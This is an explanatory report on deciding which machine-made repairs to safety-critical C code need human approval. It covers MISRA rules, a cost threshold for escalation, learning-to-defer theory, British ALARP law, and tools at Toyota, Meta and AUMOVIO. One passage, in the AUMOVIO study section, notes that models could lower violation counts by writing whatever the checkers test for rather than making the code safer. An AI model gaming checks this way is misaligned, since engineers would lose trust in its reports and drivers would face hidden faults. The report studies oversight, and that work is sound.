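# Automatic repair or human review in safety-critical code: how the line is drawn

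## What automatic repair and human review are in safety-critical software

Automatic program repair uses software to fix faulty code that a programmer would otherwise fix by hand. In code review, a second person reads a change before it joins the product. This has been the main human check on software since Michael Fagan formalised inspections at IBM in 1976. For decades repair tools were too weak to put much pressure on reviewers, but they have since improved. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from popular Python projects, the share that AI systems resolve rose from about 1.7% with an early GPT-4 set-up to more than 80%.

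Review capacity has not kept up with the supply of code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer at the company rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents behind more than 80% of the increase. The typical change roughly doubled in size, and the share that reviewers handled within 24 hours fell. The extreme case of this trend is a project in which AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision, which *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) calls a "lights-off" software factory.

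Much of this code runs websites and apps. The stakes are higher in cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong repair can hurt someone, and in banks, where it can cost customers their money. Organisations in these fields have to decide which machine-made changes need a reviewer's approval before they go in.

### Safety-critical software and integrity levels

Software is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people. A fault in a car's braking code can be fatal, but the same car may also run radio software whose faults are only a nuisance. Safety standards therefore grade software by how much harm its failure could do. This grade, called an integrity level, determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the software.

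The car industry uses the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from the standard ISO 26262. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and grade each one on three scales: how severe the injuries would be (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The levels in the standard's table match the sum of the three grades. A total of 10, the maximum, gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed scores the maximum on all three scales, so the code that must prevent it inherits level D.

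The safety level is assigned to the function, not the edit, so a one-character change in an ASIL D function is still a change to ASIL D code. The level reflects only how much harm a failure could do, not how likely a particular repair is to be wrong.

### The life of one change

Suppose a test bench shows that an engine controller accepted a speed reading of 7,000 revolutions per minute, although a requirement limits valid readings to between 800 and 6,000. An engineer reproduces the fault and traces it to a function and the requirement that function must satisfy. At the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, comments in the code cite requirement numbers for this purpose. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, describe this link between code and requirements as what makes review and certification possible.

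The engineer or a machine then writes a patch, which is the set of edited lines. A static analyser checks the patched code against rules without running it. MISRA (2020), the consortium behind the most widely used coding rules for C, says this check should be finished before code review or unit testing, because checking late leads to rework that can easily introduce new defects.

A message from the analyser does not by itself justify an edit, because it may be a correct diagnosis of a violation, a possible violation, a false alarm, or a genuine issue that breaks no rule. Engineers usually fix the code when the diagnosis is correct. The other messages need investigation, and if the engineers leave the code unchanged, MISRA expects a qualified technical authority to approve their written reasons.

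Unit tests then run the changed function by itself, and integration tests run it with the rest of the program. A reviewer checks the patch against the requirement and approves it, rejects it or sends it back. After approval, the patch goes into the shared code, a step developers call committing, merging or landing. Release comes later, when a build containing the patch goes into vehicles. At Meta, the gap between landing and release is short, and engineers deploy in stages, watch the logs and roll back quickly if something breaks. To fix a faulty release, a carmaker has to reach vehicles that are already on the road.

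### Grades of automation

A machine can take over some or all of this sequence. Proposing a repair means suggesting a patch, applying it means merging it into the shared code, and releasing it without review means putting it into the product before any person has examined it. A tool that applies repairs automatically may still leave every release to an engineer.

| Grade | What the machine does | What the person does |
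|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Shows a possible patch | Decides whether to use it and makes the edit |
| Apply after approval | Prepares the patch and merges it on approval | Approves or rejects that patch |
| Apply with a delay for veto | Merges the patch when a waiting period ends | Can stop it in time; silence lets it through |
| Apply with later review | Merges the patch at once | Reads it afterwards |
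| Apply with no review | Merges the patch at once | Sets the policy but does not read the patch |

Auto-repair is a machine-made change that goes in without a person approving that particular change. In its least automated form, the change goes in after a delay unless a person vetoes it. Escalation sends the change, or the problem behind it, to a human reviewer for a decision. The threshold is the score or rule that separates auto-repair from escalation.

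Such ladders are older than AI coding tools. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a ten-level scale of automation that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. At one level in between, the human has a limited time to veto the computer's action. SAE J3016, which defines six levels of driving automation, later made the approach familiar in the car industry.

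Systems in use already cover most of the grades. *Agentic AI for a Zero-Accident Future* reports that MISRA Copilot, which Woven by Toyota built with Microsoft, delivers its fixes only as pull requests, proposed changes that an engineer has to accept. Meta's RADAR system goes further and lands AI-written changes that pass its checks after a configurable delay, during which a reviewer can still reject them. Changes from fully specified scripts, such as a mechanical reordering of imports, skip even the individual AI review once engineers have vetted the script. Low-risk changes by human authors can ship at once and be reviewed after they land, and changes that pass stricter checks can skip that review too.

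### The MISRA C rules

Many of the repairs in dispute correct violations of MISRA C, a set of coding guidelines. According to *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018), the MISRA project began in 1990 with British support and published its first C guidelines for the car industry in 1998. Developers of critical software in every sector now use them. C needs such guidelines because the language standard imposes no requirements on what some constructs do, which is called undefined behaviour, and because C performs no run-time error checking of its own. MISRA C reduces the chances for mistakes by restricting programmers to a subset of the language.

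*Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) counts 175 guidelines in the 2012 edition of MISRA C with its second amendment. Of these, 158 are rules, where compliance depends only on the source code and the details of the compiler. The other 17 are directives, where compliance may also depend on requirements, designs or other documents.

Each MISRA guideline has a category that determines whether a violation may stay in the code. Code must never violate a mandatory guideline. It may violate a required one only under a formal deviation, a documented justification that a designated technical authority must accept. Advisory guidelines are recommendations to follow as far as is practical. A team may therefore leave a violation of a required guideline in place if its deviation is accepted, but a tool that edits every violation removes that option. The option is useful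 for code with a proven track record, where MISRA warns that the risk of introducing a defect may outweigh the benefit of compliance.

Rules also differ in decidability. A rule is decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether a program complies with it. Rules about names, types and syntax are decidable, but rules that depend on run-time facts, such as a variable's value or whether execution reaches a certain line, generally are not. Of the 158 rules, 37 are undecidable.

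Better tools will not remove this limit. A checker that could always tell whether a program divides by zero could also tell whether any program stops. One would replace the program's own divisions by zero with harmless code and insert a deliberate one just before every point where the program ends. The altered program would then divide by zero exactly when the original stops. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can determine whether every program stops. Bagnara and colleagues point out that variations of the argument cover buffer overflows and every other run-time error. A tool for an undecidable rule must therefore sometimes return "don't know". Some tools report nothing in those cases and miss real violations, while others report them and raise false alarms.

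The last property is analysis scope. A tool can check some rules one translation unit (a source file and the headers it includes) at a time, but needs the code of the whole system to check others. Most undecidable rules need the whole system because the relevant values often come from elsewhere in the program.

A rule's decidability and scope determine how much of a repair a tool can verify. If the rule is decidable and applies to a single file, a correctly configured tool can find every violation without false positives and confirm that each one is gone after the repair. If the rule is undecidable, the tool may "repair" code that was never wrong and may be unable to confirm the result. If the scope is the whole system, the evidence may be in files that the tool has not read.

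Even when a rule is decidable, checking it shows only whether the code complies. AdaCore's *MISRA C*, a table of the 2025 edition, lists the rule that every switch statement must have a default branch as required and decidable. A switch statement picks a branch according to a value, and a machine can satisfy the rule by adding a default branch that does nothing. Whether a brake controller should ignore an unexpected value or move to a safe state is a design decision, which a check for the missing branch does not address.

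### Two running examples

One repair that will recur in this report is adding the suffix U to an integer constant in C. The suffix marks the constant as unsigned, meaning that its type has no negative values. MISRA C Rule 7.2 requires it on every constant that the compiler already represents in an unsigned type. AdaCore lists the rule as required and decidable. A single file is enough to check it, since the result depends on the constant's value, base and suffix and on the compiler's integer sizes. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 7.2* gives a 32-bit example in which 0x80000000 breaks the rule because it is too large for a signed integer, while 0x7FFFFFFF, which is smaller by one, does not.

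Adding the U suffix to 0x80000000 changes neither its value nor its type, so the program behaves exactly as before. Adding it to 0x7FFFFFFF can change the program's behavior, because that constant is signed and the suffix makes it unsigned. For example, −1 < 0x7FFFFFFF is true, but −1 < 0x7FFFFFFFU is false, because C first converts the −1 to a very large unsigned number. Programmers sometimes add the suffix on purpose to constants that don't require it. Luparini's (2023) patch for the Xen hypervisor, *xen: fix violations of MISRA C:2012 Rule 7.2*, added it to the constants that broke the rule and in some cases to others nearby. A tool configured with the wrong integer size could do the same by accident.

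The other repair adds a missing null check. A pointer holds a memory address, and a null pointer points to nothing. Using a null pointer to reach data (dereferencing it) is undefined behaviour. In an example modelled on one in Zinovyeva and colleagues, an ASIL D function receives a pointer to engine data and validates the engine speed without first checking whether the pointer is null. The function's callers may or may not all guarantee that the pointer is valid.

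Neither Directive 4.1 nor Rule 1.3 of MISRA C requires a null check inside every function, and a reliable guarantee from the callers can meet the concern behind both. Directive 4.1, a required guideline, calls for minimising run-time failures, and MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 D4.1* lists pointer dereferencing among the things to check. Rule 1.3, which AdaCore lists as required and undecidable, bans undefined behaviour.

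Checkers differ on whether a function must check its own inputs. The pattern checkers that Zinovyeva and colleagues built count a missing local check as a violation whatever the callers do. On that measure, AUMOVIO's production C code averaged 2.45 coding-pattern violations per function, against 1.22 for the best AI model. The researchers do not conclude that the AI code is safer, because they found that the engineers often leave out checks that a caller or another part of the module makes unnecessary. Microsoft's *NullCheck rule (kmdf)* for Windows drivers does not flag a function that uses a pointer parameter without checking it, on the assumption that callers must supply a valid one.

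If a machine inserts the check and the callers already guarantee the pointer, the new branch never runs. It still takes up memory, complicates timing analysis, and may break another required rule, which bans conditions that always give the same result. If some caller can pass a null pointer, the function needs protection, but someone has to decide what it should do when that happens. A check that simply returns may leave an old result in place for the caller to read as valid. The position of the check also matters. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University describes a driver that used a pointer before testing it. The compiler could legally delete the test, because the earlier use implied that the pointer was not null.

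### Four positions

Four positions differ on where to draw the line between automatic repair and human review. Koide and colleagues require an engineer to approve every change. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, sorts changes by consequence, so a bank's credit-approval code needs a person's consent before the machine writes it and again before deployment, while internal logging code needs only monitoring. Adams and colleagues sort changes by predicted risk and by the track record of the tool that produced them. Monperrus would replace human reviewers with automated ones for most changes, but keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code that requires a legally accountable person. They disagree on several questions of fact: whether passing tests and checkers shows that a repair is correct, whether a system can identify which of its repairs are wrong, how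 much human reviewers catch that automation misses, and whether a good record on ordinary software carries over to rare, severe failures. Another question is what safety standards and regulators will accept, and when they allow a tool to replace a reviewer.

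## The costs a threshold balances

Reviewing a repair takes time, and skipping the review risks harm. A simple rule for choosing between them needs four quantities. The error rate, e, is the share of machine-made repairs in a class that are wrong. The loss, L, is the average cost of a wrong repair that gets into the code. The review cost, R, covers the reviewer's time and the cost of the delay. The miss rate, m, is the share of wrong repairs that the reviewer lets through.

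### The escalation rule

If a team applies a repair without review, its expected cost is eL. If the team sends the repair to a reviewer, it pays R every time and still suffers the loss from the wrong repairs that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is R + emL. Auto-repair is cheaper when

eL < R + emL

Moving emL to the left gives e(1 − m)L < R. The left side is now the harm that a review can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the price of the review. Dividing by (1 − m)L gives the threshold:

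e < R / ((1 − m)L)

In this illustrative example, a review costs $60, the reviewer misses half of the wrong repairs, and a wrong repair in an internal reporting tool costs $6,000 on average. The threshold is then 60 / (0.5 × 6,000), or 2 wrong repairs in 100. If 1 repair in 100 is wrong, auto-repair costs $60 per change and review costs $90, so the team should skip the review. If 4 in 100 are wrong, auto-repair costs $240 and review costs $180.

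In a braking function, where a wrong repair costs $6 million on average, the threshold falls to 2 in 100,000. A tool that is wrong once in 100 repairs is far above that. Its expected cost per change would be $60,000 with auto-repair and $30,060 with review. Review is better, but it still leaves an expected loss of $30,000, so the team should not make the repair unless it is worth more than that. The rule compares only auto-repair and review. It omits the option of making no repair, which for a MISRA violation may mean documenting a deviation and leaving proven code alone.

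### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also reject good repairs. If they reject a share f of them, and each is worth V, review costs an extra (1 − e)fV and the threshold becomes (R + fV) / ((1 − m)L + fV). With f at 10% and V at $300, the threshold for the reporting tool rises from 2 in 100 to just under 3 in 100. The correction favours auto-repair, but it affects the threshold much less than a change in L does.

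The error rate is an average, so it depends on how the team defines the class. Suppose a tool adds the U suffix to 1,000 constants. The suffix changes nothing for 990 of them, but for the other 10 it changes the type and breaks a comparison. The class has an error rate of 1 in 100, which passes the reporting tool's threshold. Checking each constant's type would split the class in two, with the 990 correct repairs in one and the 10 wrong ones in the other.

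The rule also counts a separate review cost for each change. When a script makes the same edit in 500 files, however, an engineer can review the script once. This cuts the review cost per change from $60 to 12 cents and lowers the threshold for the reporting tool to 4 in 100,000, so review is worth its cost even when errors are very rare. This supports Meta's practice of vetting fully specified scripts only once.

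Finally, a team learns its error rate largely from the repairs that people review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same problem on social media platforms, where human moderators see only the posts that an algorithm sends them and the algorithm learns from their verdicts. The paper proposes sending some posts to moderators mainly to learn from their verdicts. A team that automatically repairs a whole class of defects could likewise keep reviewing a sample of those repairs.

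### How the miss rate moves the threshold

The table keeps the review cost at $60 and changes only the miss rate.

| Miss rate (m) | Threshold when L = $6,000 | Threshold when L = $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 in 100 | 10 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | Every repair qualifies | 1 in 1,000 |

Worse reviewers make auto-repair look better, even though the repairs are no safer, because the team gets less for its $60. For the braking function, a high miss rate is a reason to improve the review or add another check before considering dropping the reviewer.

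The miss rate may also depend on how many changes the team escalates. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists workload among the strongest influences on review quality and warns that overloaded reviewers may approve changes with little scrutiny to clear their queue. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) similarly said that AI-written code adds to the review burden, which leads to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews.

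Records of actual reviews are consistent with this account but don't prove it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in open-source projects. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

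The researchers think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. However, they had no measure of code quality, and more approvals would be reasonable if the agents had improved. They also found almost no correlation between waiting time and approval, so the study does not show that the queue itself made reviewers lenient.

If queues do raise the miss rate, a cautious threshold can partly cancel its own benefit, because each extra escalated change delays the others and may cause reviewers to read them less carefully. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm accounts for the delay by sending a post to a person only if the loss this would avoid exceeds the estimated harm from lengthening the queue. The bar for review therefore rises with the length of the queue. Their model assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly, so it covers the effect of congestion on R but not on m.

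### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The escalation rule has a long history in pattern recognition. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best policy for a machine with a reject option, meaning that it may decline to classify an input. The machine should decline when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the cost of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which an error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, so the machine should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. Whether it is 88% or 96% sure makes no difference. A repair team likewise needs to know only whether its error rate is above or below the threshold, although at 2 in 100,000, establishing even that takes a very large number of clean repairs.

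Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every declined case, whoever handles it next. If the reviewer never misses anything, the escalation rule reduces to this form, e < R / L. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped the constant cost and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a machine is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor who would take over is even worse. The machine should then decide the case itself, because its uncertainty is a reason to defer only if the person is likely to do better.

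*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that when all errors are equally serious, the best policy is to defer whenever the machine's expected error exceeds the expert's. If we add a charge for the expert's time to the expert's side, the comparison for repairs is between eL and emL + R, as in the escalation rule. The paper also shows that a machine trained without regard to the expert can use its limited capacity on cases the expert already handles well. For code, this suggests that a repair tool is most valuable on the kinds of fault that reviewers tend to miss.

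The theory is weaker when conditions change. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares policies on a fixed mix of cases and notes that its analysis does not cover changes in the experts' behaviour or availability. A review team whose queue is growing faces both kinds of change. The theory also depends on accurate probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the machine's probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. In code, the U suffix and the null check could have separate thresholds for the same reason.

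### Kinds of threshold

A team can set its cut-off by assigning a cost to each review, by fixing the highest error rate it will accept, or by fixing the share of changes it wants to automate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three lead to the same form of policy, accepting cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and rejecting those above it. The choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience, but it becomes important when the mix of changes or the model shifts.

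| Threshold | Example | If changes become riskier | If a new model shifts the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Auto-repair if the estimated chance of error is below 2 in 100 | More changes go to review | The cut-off may let in worse repairs until the team recalibrates it |
| Percentile | Auto-repair the lowest-risk 50% | The same share goes through, at higher risk | Little changes if the ranking is still good |
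| Review budget | People review the riskiest 200 a day | Riskier changes miss the cut | Little changes if the ranking is still good |
| Hard rule | People review all ASIL D changes | The listed code still goes to review | Nothing changes |

Only a probability threshold applies the escalation rule directly, and it needs calibrated scores: repairs with a stated 2% chance of error should be wrong about 2% of the time. Code models' scores are often poorly calibrated. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports that standard corrections can bring the stated probabilities closer to the actual error rates on average without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

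A percentile cut-off requires only that the scores rank changes well. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that filters machine-made patches at Google, notes that percentiles reduce the problem of drifting scores and suit a team that can review only a limited number of patches. But a percentile sets the share of changes that pass and doesn't limit how many of them are wrong. If the error rate among the half ranked safest rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, that half still passes, with ten times as many wrong repairs. A team that computes the percentile once and keeps the resulting score as its cut-off is as exposed to drift as one that uses a fixed score.

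*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a fixed budget of reviews when nobody can put a price on a review and the bottleneck is how fast people can process cases. A budget keeps the queue short, which may keep the miss rate from rising. Its safety depends on what happens to the changes that exceed it. If a team reviews 200 changes a day and auto-repairs the rest, a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 daily changes increases the number that go unreviewed from 800 to 1,800. If the team discards the rest, as in a system that shows people only its most promising patches, no change is accepted without review. A budget can also limit automatic repairs. Adams and colleagues describe daily caps on how many changes each of Meta's AI repair recipes may land, which limit the damage if a recipe goes wrong.

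A hard rule applies regardless of a change's score. Meta's system, which otherwise relies on percentiles, never auto-lands code that falls under the financial-reporting controls of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and it permanently blocks some recipes that have caused incidents. Such rules still work when a model is confidently wrong. But they protect only the code that someone thought to list, and they stay just as strict when the tools improve. If AI doubles the number of changes to listed code, reviewers have twice as many of those changes to review.

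### The objection to pricing harm

For safety-critical code, L includes injuries and deaths, and the escalation rule weighs them against an engineer's time. A practical objection is that the cost of declining is hard to set when its units differ from those of the cost of an error, as Franc and colleagues note. A moral objection is that people are entitled to some level of protection whatever it costs. A driver who never agreed to the trade might reasonably reject the argument that a review was not worth $60.

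British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. Employers must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a measure may be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits.

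Gross disproportion has no official formula, but HSE cites rules of thumb from the nuclear industry, where costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public. Adding such a factor, D, to the escalation rule changes the threshold to R / (D(1 − m)L). A factor of 10 lowers the threshold for the braking function from 2 in 100,000 to 2 in a million.

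The factor still requires a price on lives, so it will not satisfy someone who objects to pricing them at all. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values a prevented death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices. In its worked example, an explosion with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk over a plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300, and a factor of 10 raises what the company might have to spend to about £93,000.

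A limit on tolerable risk answers the moral objection better, because it doesn't depend on the cost of review. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the ALARP test applies. HSE offers these figures as guidelines for industrial hazards, not specifically for software.

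The same method can still set a limit for repairs. Suppose a car receives 1,000 automatic repairs a year, and each wrong one gives its driver a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year. To keep the added risk below 1 in a million, no more than 1 in 100,000 of the installed repairs may be wrong. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the tool's error rate can be twice as high, or 1 in 50,000. Above that rate, the repairs exceed the limit even with review, and the tool should not make them. The same wrong repair may also reach every car of that model, and HSE warns that a low risk to each person can add up to a total that society will not accept.

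HSE's checklist also rules out using a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid relevant good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. Where individual review is accepted good practice, a team therefore could not drop it merely because reviewers are expensive, but would have to show that its automated checks clearly work at least as well.

How strictly to apply ALARP is still politically contested in Britain. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an overly conservative culture for disproportionate decisions and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define what risk is tolerable. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), the government backed all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026.

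### The four positions in terms of the rule

Koide and colleagues' requirement that an engineer approve every change makes sense if L is so large, or e so hard to establish, that no class of repair can be shown to fall below the threshold. It also depends on m being well below 1, because approval by a reviewer who misses nearly everything adds work but little safety.

Kang's sorting by consequence relies on L. In the two worked cases, L differed by a factor of a thousand, and so did the threshold. A team can often judge, before any repair exists, how much harm a piece of code could do, but it can estimate the error rate only from experience. The approach is least helpful within a single level, where it treats a harmless suffix and a doubtful null check the same way.

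Adams and colleagues hold that e differs enough between changes to act on, and that a risk score or a tool's track record can reveal the differences. R matters too, because reviewers' time is scarce and each low-risk change in the queue delays a riskier one. The approach is no longer justified if the score ranks changes badly.

Monperrus's case for automated reviewers is mainly about R and m. A machine's review costs little, so what matters is how much a human review would add after it. Suppose 4 in 100 repairs to the reporting tool are wrong and an automated reviewer catches 80% of the errors. That leaves about 0.8 in 100 wrong, which is below the tool's threshold of 2 in 100, so a human review is no longer worth its cost. For the braking function, 0.8 in 100 is 400 times the threshold, so a human review is still worth its cost unless the person misses almost all of the errors that the machine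 missed.

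## The case for an engineer's approval of every change

Under the strictest of the four positions, software may find a fault, draft the repair and run every available check, but a qualified engineer must approve each change before it enters the shared code. Supporters argue that someone must answer for a change that could hurt people, and that a system that wrote a repair is badly placed to judge whether it needs a closer look.

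### Who answers for the change

At Woven by Toyota, Koide and colleagues base the rule that an engineer must approve every change on jidoka, Toyota's principle of automation with a human touch. Machines do the repetitive work, while engineers make the final decisions and remain accountable for them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes the same division for code review in general, where AI agents would prepare reports and only people could merge changes. Practitioners surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) also expected people to keep reviewing AI-written code, and some mentioned legal risk.

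An AI reviewer cannot share responsibility the way a colleague does. Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) said they shared accountability with their team when colleagues reviewed their code, but were solely accountable when a language model reviewed it.

An engineer can approve a change without examining it properly. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a developer who skims an AI-written change and approves it, although it contains a division by zero. The program later fails and a student cannot enrol. The approver is easy to name, but Camargo argues that an inquiry must also examine the review, the release process, the software that coordinates the model and the organisation running the service. If the fault were in a brake controller, the approver's name would help investigators after a crash, but accountability would prevent the crash only if it made reviewers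 careful enough to notice the fault.

### How MISRA Copilot prepares a proposal

When Woven by Toyota moves prototype driver-assistance software towards production, engineers have to deal with the MISRA violations that a static analyser finds. Microsoft's *Woven by Toyota and Azure OpenAI Service automate 80% of software code* (2025) reports that engineers corrected about 60,000 violations in a single module. MISRA Copilot drafts such corrections.

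The tool first searches a database of past fixes from Woven by Toyota and its parent company and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Three AI agents then work in turn. The Coder drafts a fix. The Reviewer checks its structure, readability and maintainability and suggests changes, and the Coder revises the fix until the Reviewer accepts it. The Evaluator then checks the fix against the MISRA rules, writes a justification and assigns a confidence score. The result goes to GitHub as an annotated pull request, which an engineer accepts or rejects.

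In a proof of concept on the company's own driver-assistance code, MISRA Copilot resolved 81.5% of violations, and 97.1% of the code it generated was syntactically correct. In the first trials, a single general-purpose model had resolved about 50%. Koide and colleagues present retrieval and the three agents as the way to raise accuracy, but according to Microsoft's chronology, a switch from GPT-4o to the newer o1 model had already raised the rate to about 80% before the company proposed the three agents. If the trials were comparable, this suggests that most of the gain came from the better model and that the agents mainly added the explanations engineers need for review.

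Neither figure measures how many repairs were correct. Code is syntactically correct if a compiler can parse it, and the comparison −1 < 0x7FFFFFFFU parses even though the U suffix has reversed its result. A violation is resolved when the code no longer breaks the rule, which adding an empty default branch also achieves. MISRA (2025), introducing its guidelines for automatic code generators, cautions that compliance alone does not ensure error-free software. Woven by Toyota and Microsoft have not published how many repairs changed the program's behaviour, how many pull requests engineers rejected or edited, how long the reviews took, or whether fixes with high confidence scores were more often correct.

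In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) report a more useful measure for a different tool that repairs static-analysis warnings. They inspected 291 cases by hand and judged 86.3% of the fixes correct. If MISRA Copilot did equally well on a module with 60,000 violations, it would resolve 48,900 of them, and about 6,700 of those repairs would be wrong. A reviewer who missed half of the errors would let about 3,350 through.

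An average can also hide large differences between rules. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked chatbots to fix violations of one MISRA C++ rule at a time. DeepSeek fixed every violation of two rules and none of a third. Meta AI fixed every violation of one rule, but on another it identified only 4 of 21. These models are more than a year old, but a figure like 81.5% could hide similar differences. An engineer reviewing the proposals would need the rate for each rule to know which ones to read closely.

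Woven by Toyota says the tool is still under evaluation, so its saving of several million dollars is a forecast. The actual saving will depend on how much review the proposals need.

### Checks that the engineer controls

The second reason for human approval is that a generator is poorly placed to judge its own work. The assistant that Zinovyeva and colleagues built for AUMOVIO with Amazon Web Services in 2026 addresses this problem. It gives engineers three tools. Generate writes a function from its interface, documentation and requirements, Edit revises existing code, and Verify checks code against AUMOVIO's rules.

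In most coding assistants, the AI agent decides when to run a checker. Here engineers can also run `verify` themselves, at any time on any code, including code they wrote by hand. The researchers argue that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". They take this principle from safety-critical review, where a different party controls the check, and cite earlier findings that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback.

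This independence is limited because, although the engineer decides when to run verify, the tool applies the same rules that the generator receives in its prompt. A clean result on generated code therefore shows that the model followed its instructions, but the code may still have faults that the rules don't cover. The researchers say qualified engineers must review everything the assistant produces. They also recommend logging prompts, model versions and analyser reports, which would help an investigator reconstruct how a faulty change got through.

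### Why the generated code broke fewer rules

The researchers tested the rules on 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, 574 in C and 248 in C++. Engineers had written all of them before the assistant existed. The models wrote their own versions from the documentation and requirements, and automatic checkers counted the violations in both sets. Coding rules cover pointer checks, array bounds and the like, while architecture rules cover how modules fit together. The table gives the average number of violations per function.

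| Author of the code | C coding | C architecture | C++ coding | C++ architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on curated data | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompted | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

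Every model's C code broke fewer rules than the engineers' code already in production vehicles. But these counts don't measure safety, so they aren't a strong argument for letting a model write the code without a human check.

The researchers reject that reading because, as in the null-check example, the checkers penalise engineers for leaving out checks that the callers make unnecessary. Each checker searches a function's text for patterns and cannot follow a value from one function to another. A model without information about the callers adds the null check and scores better than the engineer, even though the two versions behave identically in the finished product.

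The models also had the rules in their prompts, with examples of code that passed and code that failed. A model could lower its violation count by writing the constructs that the checkers test for, whether or not they made the function safer. The C++ results fit this account, because the C++ rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions and less on local checks, and the engineers had the fewest coding violations there.

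The explanation is plausible, but the researchers based it on inspecting the outputs and did not count how many of the engineers' violations were harmless omissions. They also did not compile the generated functions, run unit tests or check the functions against their requirements. The study's violation counts therefore cannot establish which set of code is safer.

This matters for automatic repair because a tool could easily treat each violation as something to fix. At 2.45 coding violations per function, the 574 C functions alone would give it about 1,400 places to edit in code that is already on the road. MathWorks' *Turning AI Coding Agents into Trusted Verification Engineers with Polyspace Agentic Toolkit* describes a loop in which an AI agent generates fixes and reruns the analysis until the issues are gone. Polyspace is an established analyser and can analyse much more than text patterns,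 but a loop that ends only when the report is clean favours editing the code over documenting a deviation. MISRA says that the freedom to deviate carries "great responsibility", which is a reason to have an engineer decide whether to deviate.

### What nine developers reported

Nine AUMOVIO developers volunteered to use the assistant for two weeks on their own production tasks and then answered a survey. They rated the experience 3.89 out of 5 on average. Four used the assistant daily, and four used it rarely.

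The researchers' main result is that verify was the most-used tool, but it received only 4 of 10 votes, against 3 each for generate and edit. They advise treating only large gaps as informative, and a one-vote lead is too small to qualify. A more interesting finding is that some developers ran verify on human-written code, which suggests that they valued the check for its own sake.

The developers also trusted the output less than its scores might suggest. Only one said it always conformed to the rules, while five said most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never.

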